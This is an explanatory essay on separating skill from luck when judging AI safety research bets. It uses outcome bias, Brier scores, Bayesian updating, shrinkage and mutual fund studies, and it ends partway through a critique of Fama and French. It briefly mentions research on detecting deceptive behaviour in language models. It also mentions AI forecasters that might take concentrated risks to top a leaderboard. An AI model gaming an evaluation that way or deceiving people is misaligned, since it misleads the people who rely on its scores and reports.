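# Separating skill from luck when judging AI safety research bets

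## What would it mean to be skilled, and not lucky, at choosing AI safety research?

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems, especially the most capable ones, from causing serious harm. This includes harm from people misusing the systems and from systems pursuing aims their developers never intended. Interpretability, one branch of the field, studies a trained model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Suppose a funder pays for a two-year interpretability project. The team may fail to produce a method that other researchers can use even if the project was a good choice, or produce one even if it was a poor choice. If the team succeeds, the funder will probably feel that it chose well either way, and outsiders will probably agree.

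Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* describes a real case of this kind, a grant of $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger for interpretability research, open-source course materials and a mentorship programme. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest funder in the field. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that it gave about $400 million to AI safety across 226 grants in 2025, and expects it to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors, moved about $60 million in 2025. Manifund, an open platform where "regrantors" each decide alone what to support, made 234 grants worth about $6 million in total.

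Each of these grants is a research bet, meaning a commitment of time or money to a line of research before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Researchers also make such bets with years of their careers. Skill at betting is a repeatable tendency to choose better than others who had the same information and resources. Luck is the part of an outcome that would not recur if someone made the same choice again in similar conditions. In a 2013 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin gave three conditions for luck: it happens to a person or an organisation, it can be good or bad, and it is reasonable to think that things could have gone differently. By that standard, hard work does not count as luck.

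A hit rate is the share of someone's bets that succeed by a stated criterion, so a funder with 3 successes in 20 grants has a hit rate of 15%. The base rate is the hit rate of a whole comparison class, such as all interpretability grants of similar size, and it serves as the starting estimate for any one member. Mauboussin recommends starting there because people who look only at the details of their own case tend to be overconfident. He is ambivalent about this advice, though, because most entrepreneurs fail but a few create enormous value, and a society that wants those few needs people who ignore the odds. Safety funders who back long shots could defend their bets in the same way.

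### Three things people call success

A hit rate means nothing until somebody fixes the criterion, and people who discuss AI safety use "success" for at least three different things.

One way to succeed is to correctly predict an event, such as a model passing a given test by a given date. Whoever wrote the question decides whether the prediction came true, using a rule that should be set before the event. Someone can predict correctly without funding or discovering anything, and people disagree about whether the AI safety community's early predictions about AI progress also show good judgment about research.

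A technique can succeed by performing well on a task, usually in comparison with the best existing method. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call with $300,000 to $1 million per project, asks for new methods to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. According to *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*, the best current detector is supervised probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal activity. A project could therefore succeed by beating a probe. The team that built the method judges it first, but the judgment of other researchers who try to reproduce the result is more trustworthy. Developers also judge the method when they adopt or ignore it, partly on grounds of cost and convenience.

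A grant meets its aims if it delivers what the proposal promised. The funder decides whether it did, relying largely on the grantee's own account. Schmidt Sciences expects interim and final reports, along with meetings that, according to its call, "are not evaluative" and help it understand the impact of its funding. This is a sensible way to get candid reports, but it also means that a funder can close a grant without anyone having recorded whether it succeeded.

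The technique, the grant and the prediction can easily have different outcomes. Geiger's group could have taught a generation of students, and so met two of the grant's three stated purposes, without producing any method that outsiders use. A careful test of a popular technique can show that it fails, which completes the grant and proves right anyone who predicted the failure. A funder who judges each project by whichever of the three makes it look best will appear to have an excellent success rate.

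### Separating the two parts of a result

Once the criterion is fixed, the basic relation is simple:

observed result = skill + luck

If the base rate is 20%, and a funder whose long-run hit rate would be 30% succeeds in 5 of 10 bets, the observed hit rate is 30 percentage points above the base rate. Ten of those points are skill, the difference between the funder's long-run rate and the base rate, and the other twenty are luck. Nobody can see this split in a single record because the long-run rate isn't observed.

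Across a whole group of records the split becomes visible, at least in total. If skill and luck are independent of each other, their variances add up:

variance of observed results = variance of skill + variance of luck

Baseball analysts estimate how much teams differ in talent by subtracting the variance that luck would produce from the variance in teams' records. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from the average. In a passage by Phil Birnbaum that *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) reproduces, the standard deviation of teams' winning percentages over a season is 0.070. If every game were a fair coin toss, the standard deviation over g games would be the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / g, which is about 0.039 for a 162-game season. Subtracting the square of 0.039 from the square of 0.070 and taking the square root gives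 a standard deviation of 0.058 for talent. Talent thus accounts for a little over two thirds of the variance in a season's records. Over 10 games, the standard deviation of luck would be 0.158, four times as large, and statisticians have formulas for how little such a short record should change an estimate of a team's talent.

Some readers of the baseball post objected to the word "luck". One argued that even a coin toss is deterministic, so "luck" is only a name for whatever the analyst has not measured. The reply from the analysts' side was that they first calculate how much spread pure chance would produce, then attribute the remainder to talent, not luck. This answers the objection fairly well for baseball, but "talent" in the equation covers everything that makes one team's results persistently better than another's, including money. Similarly, a rich funder that sees the best applications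 before anyone else would have a high hit rate year after year without choosing any better than its rivals would in its place. That is why the definition of skill above compares people who had the same information and resources. The variance equation cannot identify those people, so somebody has to find them.

### Judging a decision by its result

Most people do not try to separate skill from luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five experiments on judging decisions by how they turned out. In the first, 20 undergraduates read 15 short medical cases and rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy,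 but it kills 8% of patients. Some versions of a case differed only in whether the operation succeeded. The students gave the physician's decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

Across all the matched pairs, the gap was 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description gave, so Baron and Hershey switched to monetary gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. The bias remained. People also rated a decision more highly when the option that the person had turned down would have paid badly. In the fourth experiment, participants also predicted the physician's future competence, knowing that hospital staff, not the physician, carried out the procedure. Their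 ratings were still 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale when the outcome was good. The effect is small, but a funder makes the same inference when it trusts someone more because a past pick succeeded.

In the last experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a partner drawing cards for them both, with each of them winning $20 for a red card. The partner drew once from an ordinary deck and once from a "mystery" deck of unknown composition. A partner who starts with the mystery deck has reason to switch to the ordinary one after losing and to stay after winning. The partner always switched, so switching after a loss was a better decision than switching after a win. Of the 29 students whose partner started with the mystery deck and won, 13 became more willing to let the partner decide again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 whose partner started with it and lost, 3 became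 more willing and 12 less.

These were small samples of students at one university. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, using preregistered hypotheses and analysis. Each person saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a larger gap than in 1988, though the change of design makes the sizes hard to compare. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, so the principle that seven of eight Pennsylvania students had endorsed looks like a minority view. Those 44 showed the bias as well.

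Outcomes still have some value as evidence. Baron and Hershey named two situations in which a judge may properly use them. In the first, the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, so a bad result may be a sign of bad information or careless thought. In the second, the judge is looking at a series of similar decisions and can use earlier results to estimate the odds of later ones. Both apply to research funding, because outsiders rarely see a funder's reasons and funders make many bets of roughly the same type. The bias is giving results more weight than they deserve, and most of the disagreement about track records in AI safety is over how much weight they deserve.

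### Scoring probabilities

People can reduce the guesswork by stating probabilities before the results are in. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose three people forecast whether each of four safety projects will produce a usable method, and only project A does.

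| Project | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster | Base rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The cautious forecaster's squared gaps are 0.25, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.13. The bold forecaster's are 0.01, 0.81, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.21 because of the large miss on project B. Someone who knew only that one in four of the projects succeeds would have scored better than the bold forecaster.

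Yet the bold forecaster, like the cautious one, rated A and B as the likelier pair, and the success did come from that pair. The two forecasters therefore had the same resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. They differed in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Half of the projects in the pair succeeded, which matches the cautious forecaster's 50% but not the bold forecaster's 90%. The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. That is 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.1875 for the cautious forecaster and 0.085 − 0.0625 + 0.1875 for the bold one, so their scores differ only because of calibration error. Someone who always states the base rate has perfect calibration and no resolution.

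The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system". Under his formula, a forecaster does best on average by stating what he really believes. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. Brier's scale runs from 0 to 2, so both figures are double what the modern formula gives. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, he found that the stated probabilities were related to how often it rained, but concluded that the forecaster needed to adjust his scale. That forecaster, like the bold one in the table, had some resolution and poor calibration.

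Luck still affects forecasting scores. If project B had also succeeded, the bold forecaster would have scored 0.01 and the cautious one still 0.13, so a single result reverses the ranking. Forecasting well is also different from choosing well, since a funder could predict very accurately how a portfolio of low-risk, dull projects would turn out.

### Why safety research is a hard case

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, pointed out in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only "a few pieces of feedback" each year on their taste, by which he meant roughly the ability to choose good problems. Weather forecasters, by contrast, learn the next day whether it rained. Many researchers use "research taste" more broadly, to include designing informative experiments and interpreting their results, where feedback can come within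 days. But the skill that matters for research bets is choosing problems, where feedback is slow. At three results a year, a researcher would need 54 years to get as many results as a baseball team gets in a 162-game season.

In what he labelled a rough note, Olah suggested ways to get more feedback, though of lower quality. A researcher can ask a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, or watch what happens when other people try an idea the researcher never pursued. The mentor's ratings are quick to get, but they measure agreement with the mentor. Christian Szegedy, one of the researchers who replied to Olah, said that most of his errors came from listening to his mentors' criticisms, and that most of his best work was on ideas that everybody at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, because researchers who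 ignored their mentors and failed seldom get asked for advice.

Funders have more bets to learn from than any single researcher, but they wait longer for results. Projects in Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI programme last one to three years, so those approved in summer 2026 will finish between 2027 and 2029. The funder will also learn little about the applicants it turned down, because a rejected research project usually leaves no result to compare. Baron and Hershey, by contrast, could tell their participants what the rejected gamble would have paid.

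Feedback on AI safety research is slow, and it also measures the wrong thing. Much of this research aims to prevent disasters from AI systems more capable than any that exist today, and nobody can yet observe whether a technique does that. Even if no disaster comes, it will be hard to say which research helped, or whether any was necessary. People therefore use proxies, such as benchmark scores, citations, adoption by AI companies, or money from another funder. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* cites money from another funder. In August 2023 four of Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research organisation that later merged with another and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The later grant is strong evidence that a much larger funder came to share the regrantors' opinion, but weaker evidence that the research makes AI safer. Manifund goes further and argues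 that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", because giving is "hits-based", meaning that a funder backs many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly.

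## How much can a few successes prove?

Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of its programme, but its argument leaves open how often funders with no special skill would have had the same successes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can be used to take that rate into account.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI safety researchers choose problems well and succeed in half of their bets, while the other 800 succeed in a fifth of theirs. A funder meets one of these researchers and knows only that they have succeeded in two of their three bets.

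A researcher in the better group has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 chance of getting two hits and one miss in any particular order. The miss can come first, second or third, so the chance of two hits in three is 3 × 0.125 = 0.375. For the others, it is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096. About 75 of the 200 better researchers will therefore have this record, and so will about 77 of the 800 others. The chance that the funder has met one of the better researchers is 75 / (75 + 77), or 49%.

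The same calculation is quicker in odds. Each hit multiplies the odds that someone is in the better group by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each miss multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Two hits and a miss multiply the odds by 3.9, which raises them from 1:4 to almost even. Three hits would raise the chance to 80%. One hit and two misses would leave it almost unchanged, at just under 20%.

The answer depends heavily on the prior, the probability that the funder starts with:

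| Share of researchers in the better group (illustrative) | Chance of being in it after two hits in three |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 80% |

Two people can correctly calculate from the same track record that a researcher has a 17% or an 80% chance of having good judgment, if they start with different assumptions about how common good judgment is. Nobody has measured how common it is among AI safety researchers, so people who disagree about a track record may really be disagreeing about that assumption.

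Even a weak update can still be useful. Before seeing any record, the funder should expect 26% of bets to succeed, the average over both groups. After seeing two of this researcher's three bets succeed, the funder should give the next one a 35% chance. That is far below the researcher's 67% success rate so far, but the funder should still prefer this researcher to an otherwise equal applicant.

### How many bets it takes

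A funder that wants more than a slight preference might set a test of skill that an ordinary researcher has at most a 5% chance of passing and a skilled one has an 80% chance of passing. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

Write p₀ for the ordinary hit rate, p₁ for the skilled one and n for the number of bets. Observed hit rates scatter around the true rate with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The pass mark has to be 1.645 of these standard deviations above p₀, because a bell curve has 5% of its area beyond that point. It also has to be 0.842 standard deviations below p₁, so that 80% of skilled researchers clear it. Both are possible only if the gap between p₀ and p₁ is at least as large as the two distances together. Solving for n gives the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards agency:

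n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The test needs 13 bets to tell a 50% hit rate from a 20% one. The numerator is 0.658 + 0.421 = 1.079, and dividing it by the gap of 0.3 and squaring gives 12.9. Telling 60% from 50% takes 153 bets, because the numerator is 1.235 and the gap is 0.1. Since the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of bets needed.

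How long this takes depends on how quickly results arrive. At the pace Olah describes in *Research Taste Exercises*, a researcher might get three results a year. A researcher who runs two-year projects one at a time gets one every two years. A funder might see 20 grants finish each year.

| Hit rates to tell apart | Bets needed | Three results a year | One two-year project at a time | Funder with 20 results a year |
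|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% from 20% | 13 | 4 years | 26 years | 8 months |
| 30% from 20% | 109 | 36 years | 218 years | 5 years |
| 60% from 50% | 153 | 51 years | 306 years | 8 years |

These figures are slightly too low, because the formula replaces a count of hits with a smooth curve. With 13 bets, the lowest pass mark that keeps false alarms under 5% is six hits, and a researcher with a 50% hit rate reaches it only 71% of the time. NIST gives a correction that adds 1 / (p₁ − p₀) bets, which raises the requirements to 17 and 163 bets. With 17 bets and a pass mark of seven, the same researcher passes 83% of the time.

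A career therefore includes enough bets to detect a very large difference in skill, but not a modest one. This is a problem for people who doubt someone's skill as well as for those who believe in it. Over 20 bets, someone with a true hit rate of 60%, against an ordinary rate of 50%, would pass a test of this kind only about 13% of the time, so failing it wouldn't show that they lack skill.

The 2026 essay *Playing in the dark* compares work on AI to poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is only about 5% of the money wagered. The edge is small because basic competence, such as folding weak hands, provides most of the benefit of skill. Over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands, according to the essay, "luck swamps skill". It concludes that apparent success or failure in making AI go well is weak evidence of how skilled someone is.

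The comparison to poker works only if people who are good at choosing research outperform others by as little as good poker players outperform ordinary ones. If the best researchers succeed two and a half times as often as the rest, 13 to 17 bets are enough to show the difference. The essay adds that humanity gets only one hand, since powerful AI will emerge only once. That is true of the final outcome, but researchers and funders make many smaller, countable bets along the way.

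### Shrinking a record towards the average

Skill probably varies by degrees instead of dividing people into two groups. Suppose, again for illustration, that researchers' long-run hit rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that one researcher succeeds in three of five bets. The raw record is 60%, but the best estimate of that researcher's long-run rate is 36%.

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it moves the estimate from the raw record towards the group average:

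estimate = average + w × (record − average)

The weight w runs from 0, which ignores the record, to 1, which takes it at face value. The best weight is the one that makes the average squared error as small as possible. An estimate with weight w misses a fraction 1 − w of the person's real difference from the average, and wrongly takes in a fraction w of their luck. If skill and luck are independent, the average squared error is

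(1 − w)² × variance of skill + w² × variance of luck

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which happens at

w = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck)

So the weight is the share of the variance in observed results that comes from skill. For baseball teams, it is 12% after 10 games, far less than over a full season. An analyst who sees a team win seven of its first ten games should expect it to win about 52% of the rest.

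For the researchers, the variance of skill is 0.1² = 0.01. Someone with a long-run hit rate p has a luck variance of p(1 − p)/5 over five bets. Across the group, p(1 − p) averages 0.3 − (0.3² + 0.01) = 0.20, so the average luck variance is 0.20/5 = 0.04. The weight is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.36.

Counts of successes allow a shortcut. R-bloggers' *Understanding empirical Bayes estimation (using baseball statistics)* describes expectations with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1, and then updates it with each person's results. Here, that means adding 20 imaginary bets with average results, 6 hits and 14 misses, to each person's real ones. The estimate is (3 + 6) / (5 + 20), again 36%. People commonly leave out everyone with a short record instead, but the article notes that this throws away useful information.

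The weight grows with the number of bets and with how much people really differ. For someone whose raw record is 60% in a group that averages 30%, the estimates are:

| Standard deviation of true hit rates (illustrative) | 5 bets | 20 bets | 80 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 32% | 36% | 45% |
| 10 points | 36% | 45% | 54% |
| 20 points | 46% | 55% | 58% |

We should therefore expect regression to the mean. If a funder picks everyone with three hits in five, their success rate will fall from 60% to about 36% on their next bets, even though their ability and effort haven't changed. Most of their original advantage was luck, but the funder may attribute the decline to complacency or to the field getting harder.

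Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested shrinkage on 18 major league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They predicted each player's batting average, the share of his at-bats that produce a hit, over the rest of the season. Their formula gave 21% of the weight to the player's own record and 79% to the group's average. The shrunken estimates were more accurate than the raw averages for 15 of the 18 players, and the raw averages had 3.5 times the total squared error.

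The method did badly for Roberto Clemente. He had batted .400, the formula shrank this to .290, and he went on to bat .346. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him as an extreme case because his other seasons had already shown that he was exceptionally good. When they limited how far the formula could move any one estimate, Clemente's became .334 and the total error fell a little further. Judging players by their raw averages could also be badly wrong. Thurman Munson batted .178 in his first 45 at-bats and .316 afterwards.

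Clemente's case matters for research because admirers of a successful researcher will often say that the ordinary average does not apply to that researcher. They will sometimes be right, but they need evidence from outside the record being judged, as baseball fans had from Clemente's earlier seasons. Otherwise they are using the three hits in five twice, first to put the researcher in an elite group and then to confirm that the researcher belongs there.

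Funders rely on track records. One principle in Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* is to look for people with strong track records, because "past performance predicts future results". Shrinkage is consistent with that principle whenever skill varies at all. But the principle would be equally true if a record's weight were 0.2 or 0.8, so it doesn't settle how much a record should count.

### The best record out of many

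So far we have assumed that the funder meets a researcher at random. In practice, it hears about people because they have succeeded, which can make luck look like skill.

A group of 100 researchers with no special skill could produce an impressive record by luck. If each makes five independent bets with a 20% chance of success, the chance that a particular researcher gets exactly four hits is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064, and the chance of five is 0.2⁵ = 0.0003. The chance of at least four is therefore 0.0067, or about 1 in 149. The chance that none of the hundred does so well is (1 − 0.0067)¹⁰⁰ = 0.51, so the odds are about even that at least one of them will get four or five hits, which people will probably attribute to skill.

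A record can still be evidence of skill when it was picked as the best of many. If 20 of the 100 researchers had a 50% hit rate, we would expect about 3.8 of them to get four or more hits, compared with about 0.5 researchers among the other 80. A researcher with such a record would then have an 87% chance of being skilled. If only one of the 100 were skilled, the chance would be 22%. A funder that can see all the records and has a reasonable prior can apply Bayes' rule to the best one just as it would to any other.

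Successes are even weaker evidence of skill when failures go unreported, so a list of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If the researcher with two hits actually made ten bets and mentioned only the successes, hearing about them should raise the probability of skill from 20% to 28%, rather than to 49%. This is because a researcher with a 20% hit rate has a 62% chance of getting at least two hits in ten bets, compared with 99% for one with a 50% hit rate. If the funder then learned that the other eight bets had failed, the probability of skill would fall to about 4%.

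People who want to come first can also take bigger risks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that is asked in September 2024 to forecast political and economic events of 2025. Many of these depend on who wins the US presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both outcomes. A forecaster that assumes one winner will do either very well or very badly on dozens of questions at once, which gives it a better chance of topping a ranking. When many systems compete, the leader's score will therefore probably overstate its ability. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models behave this way, but people do. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. A researcher who stakes every project on one unpopular idea is making the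 same kind of gamble, even if unintentionally.

### Bets that succeed or fail together

In the election example, dozens of forecasts amount to little more than one guess. Research bets can depend on each other too. Ten projects that study the internals of one type of model will all lose much of their value if developers abandon that type.

The effective sample size measures the loss of information. Suppose someone makes n bets, each with a chance s of success, and any two outcomes have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always agree. A single outcome has a variance of s(1 − s). The variance of the number of hits is the sum of these n variances plus a covariance of r × s(1 − s) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different bets:

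variance of hits = n × s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the hit rate:

variance of hit rate = s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With N independent bets, the variance of the hit rate would be s(1 − s)/N. The two are equal when

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this formula for an AI model's repeated attempts at a problem, but the algebra is the same for any set of successes and failures. For 20 bets correlated at 0.5, it gives 20 / 10.5 = 1.9, so the whole record is about as informative as two independent bets. If the true hit rate is 30%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, compared with 10 points for 20 independent bets.

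Making more bets of the same kind hardly helps, since N can never exceed 1/r. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which examines how generative AI produces false positives in science, gives the example of a correlation of 0.1, where the limit is ten and 1,000 trials contain scarcely more information than 100. Readers cannot see this limit when a report gives the number of positive cases as its main result, or when a funder lists its successful grants.

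Medical researchers face this problem when they survey patients from a limited number of doctors' practices. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, a survey paper from Vermont, explains that if patients within a practice are very similar, the effective sample size approaches the number of practices. If they were identical, measuring a second patient from the same practice would add nothing. Grants within a research agenda can be correlated in the same way. Suppose a funder divides 20 grants equally among four unrelated agendas, with a correlation of 0.5 between grants in the same agenda. The effective sample size is 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about seven, which is more than three times what it would be if all 20 grants were in one agenda with the same correlation.

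r should include only shared luck. A skilled funder's grants tend to do well together because of that skill, which is no reason to discount the record. The effect of shared luck also depends on who is being compared. If two funders support only interpretability and the whole field flourishes, both will look good, but the field's success can't explain why one did better than the other. Comparing them can therefore show who picks better projects within interpretability, but not whether interpretability was the right field, because each has made only one bet on that question.

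### When one project supplies most of the value

The calculations so far have treated all hits as equally valuable, but hits-based funders reject that assumption. Coefficient Giving compares two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, but a funder who made only grants of the first kind would have a hit rate of 100%, compared with about 10% for a funder who made only the second kind. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough.

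Payoffs like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large payoffs make up much of the total. Suppose two funders each make 20 grants. The first has ten successes worth 1 unit each, for a hit rate of 50% and a total value of 10 units. The second has one success worth 100 units, for a hit rate of 5% and a total value of 100. A funder could easily improve its hit rate by giving up the grants that might be worth 100.

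Counting value instead of hits fixes the ranking of past results, but makes it even harder to measure skill. Suppose an ordinary funder has a 1% chance of a huge success with each grant, and a skilled funder has a 2% chance. The skilled funder is worth twice as much. Yet over 20 grants, the ordinary funder has an 18% chance of at least one huge success and the skilled funder has a 33% chance, so having at least one multiplies the odds that a funder is skilled by only 1.8. By the sample-size formula, distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 1% rate takes nearly 800 grants, or about 40 years at 20 grants a year.

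Manifund's claim is true in the sense that a programme was worth its money if a single grant produced more value than the whole programme cost, however many other grants failed. Coefficient Giving gives three historical examples: the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, Katharine McCormick's funding of research that led to the contraceptive pill, and the March of Dimes' support for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. It argues that a portfolio with one of these and many failures would probably still have had a high impact per dollar.

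But a donor deciding whether to give the same people more money needs to know whether they are likely to succeed again. The three cases are weak evidence of that, partly because people remember them for their success. They show that unconventional bets can succeed on a large scale. To learn how often they do, someone would also have to count the ones that have been forgotten. Coefficient Giving does name some of its own disappointments. Its funding for gene-drive technologies against malaria has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic-preparedness spending that its grantees argued for was never authorised.

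*Playing in the dark* argues that because outcomes are heavy-tailed and nobody can tell which bets will win, the field should hold a diversified portfolio, including ideas that the consensus finds unpromising. It also notes that venture funds commit their money for a decade and do not move it in response to noisy interim results. This is sensible advice for someone who cannot identify skill, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore track records altogether, because even a venture fund has to decide whom to back in its next round.

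### Short records of very improbable successes

A few successes can show judgment if they are rare among ordinary researchers and much more common among skilled ones. The discouraging sample sizes above come from cases where ordinary researchers also succeed fairly often, or where differences in skill are small. Suppose each bet has a 2% chance of producing a certain kind of breakthrough for an ordinary researcher and a 20% chance for a skilled one. Each breakthrough then multiplies the odds of skill by 10, while each miss reduces them only slightly, multiplying them by 0.8 / 0.98 = 0.82. Two breakthroughs in three bets multiply the odds by 82. If 20% of researchers are skilled, the probability of skill rises to 95%, compared with 49% for the two ordinary hits in three at the start.

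A short record is strong evidence of skill only if a skilled person would have produced it much more often than an unskilled one, by a factor large enough to outweigh the rarity of skill. If skilled researchers had only a 4% chance of such a breakthrough, the same two successes would be just as unlikely to come from luck, but they would multiply the odds by only 3.9 and leave the probability of skill at 49% again. If only 1% of researchers are skilled, even the factor of 82 gives a probability of 45%.

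The factor is also reliable only if the successes are independent and the funder counts every bet. If both breakthroughs depended on the same lucky event, they count as roughly one, and the probability in the first example falls from 95% to about 67%. If the researcher made 30 bets and told the funder about three, the calculation has to include the other 27. Someone also has to estimate the 2% and the 20% without being swayed by the result, which is difficult once everyone knows that the idea worked.

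In 2017, for example, Coefficient Giving began funding David Baker's laboratory to bring machine learning into protein design, an approach that had struggled to attract sustained support. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He was already a leader in his field in 2017, so a Nobel Prize was far less improbable for him than for a randomly chosen chemist. How strongly the grant's success supports Coefficient Giving's judgment depends on how often funders without any special insight into machine learning would have done as well by backing leading protein designers.

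## How have other fields told skill from luck?

Mutual funds, scientists and venture capital firms have longer records than AI safety researchers, and economists and sociologists have argued for decades about how much of their performance is due to skill. Some simulate what the records would look like if nobody had any skill. Others check whether those who did well in one period also do well in the next, or compare people who were almost identical until one of them got lucky.

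### Simulating a world without skill

Suppose 100 grantmakers each make 20 grants, and a fifth of the grants succeed. If the grantmakers were equally skilled, about three would have eight or more successes by luck. If ten do, some grantmakers are probably more skilled than others, but the comparison does not show which of the ten are more skilled.

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, made this kind of comparison for 3,156 actively managed US share funds from January 1984 to September 2006. They measured each fund's alpha, which is the average return left over after subtracting what a passive portfolio with a similar mix of shares would have earned. To simulate funds without skill, they subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from all its monthly returns, which made its true alpha zero but kept its ups and downs. They then drew 273 months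 at random from the 273 in the period, allowing repeats, and recalculated every fund's alpha from those months, which could now differ from zero only by luck. They did this 10,000 times.

Within each run, every fund got the same months. This matters because funds rise and fall together, like research bets within one agenda, and simulating them separately would give the wrong spread of lucky results. Fama and French also divided each alpha by its standard error, a measure of its imprecision, so that funds with short or erratic histories would not dominate the extremes. The resulting scores, at several points in the ranking of funds, were:

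| Position in the ranking | Simulated, true alpha of zero | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, the actual funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every percentile. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year while in the sample, and investors would surely have called their managers skilled. Yet in about 90% of the simulations, the simulated fund at the same percentile scored better. Only about the top 3% did as well as they would have if every manager had just enough skill to cover the fees. Fama and French thought a few managers probably had more skill than that, but investors could not tell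 them from less skilled managers who had been very lucky. They expected cheap index funds to do about as well in future as the top 3% of past winners.

Before fees, there was evidence of skill in both tails, with the best funds doing better than luck would explain and the worst doing worse. At the 95th percentile, the actual score was higher than the simulated one in 92% of runs. To estimate how much skill there was, Fama and French gave the simulated funds true alphas with various spreads and looked for the one that reproduced the real tails. A standard deviation of about 1.25% a year fitted best. The standard error of a single fund's alpha averaged 3.4% a year, even though the average fund had 112 months of returns. With these two figures, the shrinkage formula gives a fund's own record a weight of 1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²), or 12%, the same as for a baseball team after ten games.

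The result depends on what counts as no skill. A manager whose alpha is zero after fees is good enough to earn back what the fund charges. Anyone who ran this test on research funders would have to decide whether an unskilled funder picks applications at random or follows the scores of ordinary reviewers, who may have some skill.

The main objection to the study concerns funds with short histories. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, point out that each simulation uses the same randomly drawn months for all funds, so a fund that existed for only 23 months can end up with anywhere from 11 to about 42 months of data. Fama and French had assumed that getting too few months would roughly cancel out getting too many. Harvey and Liu found that it does not, because scores based on very few months are much more often extreme. The simulations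 therefore produced too many funds that looked excellent by luck, and funds with real skill did not stand out against them.

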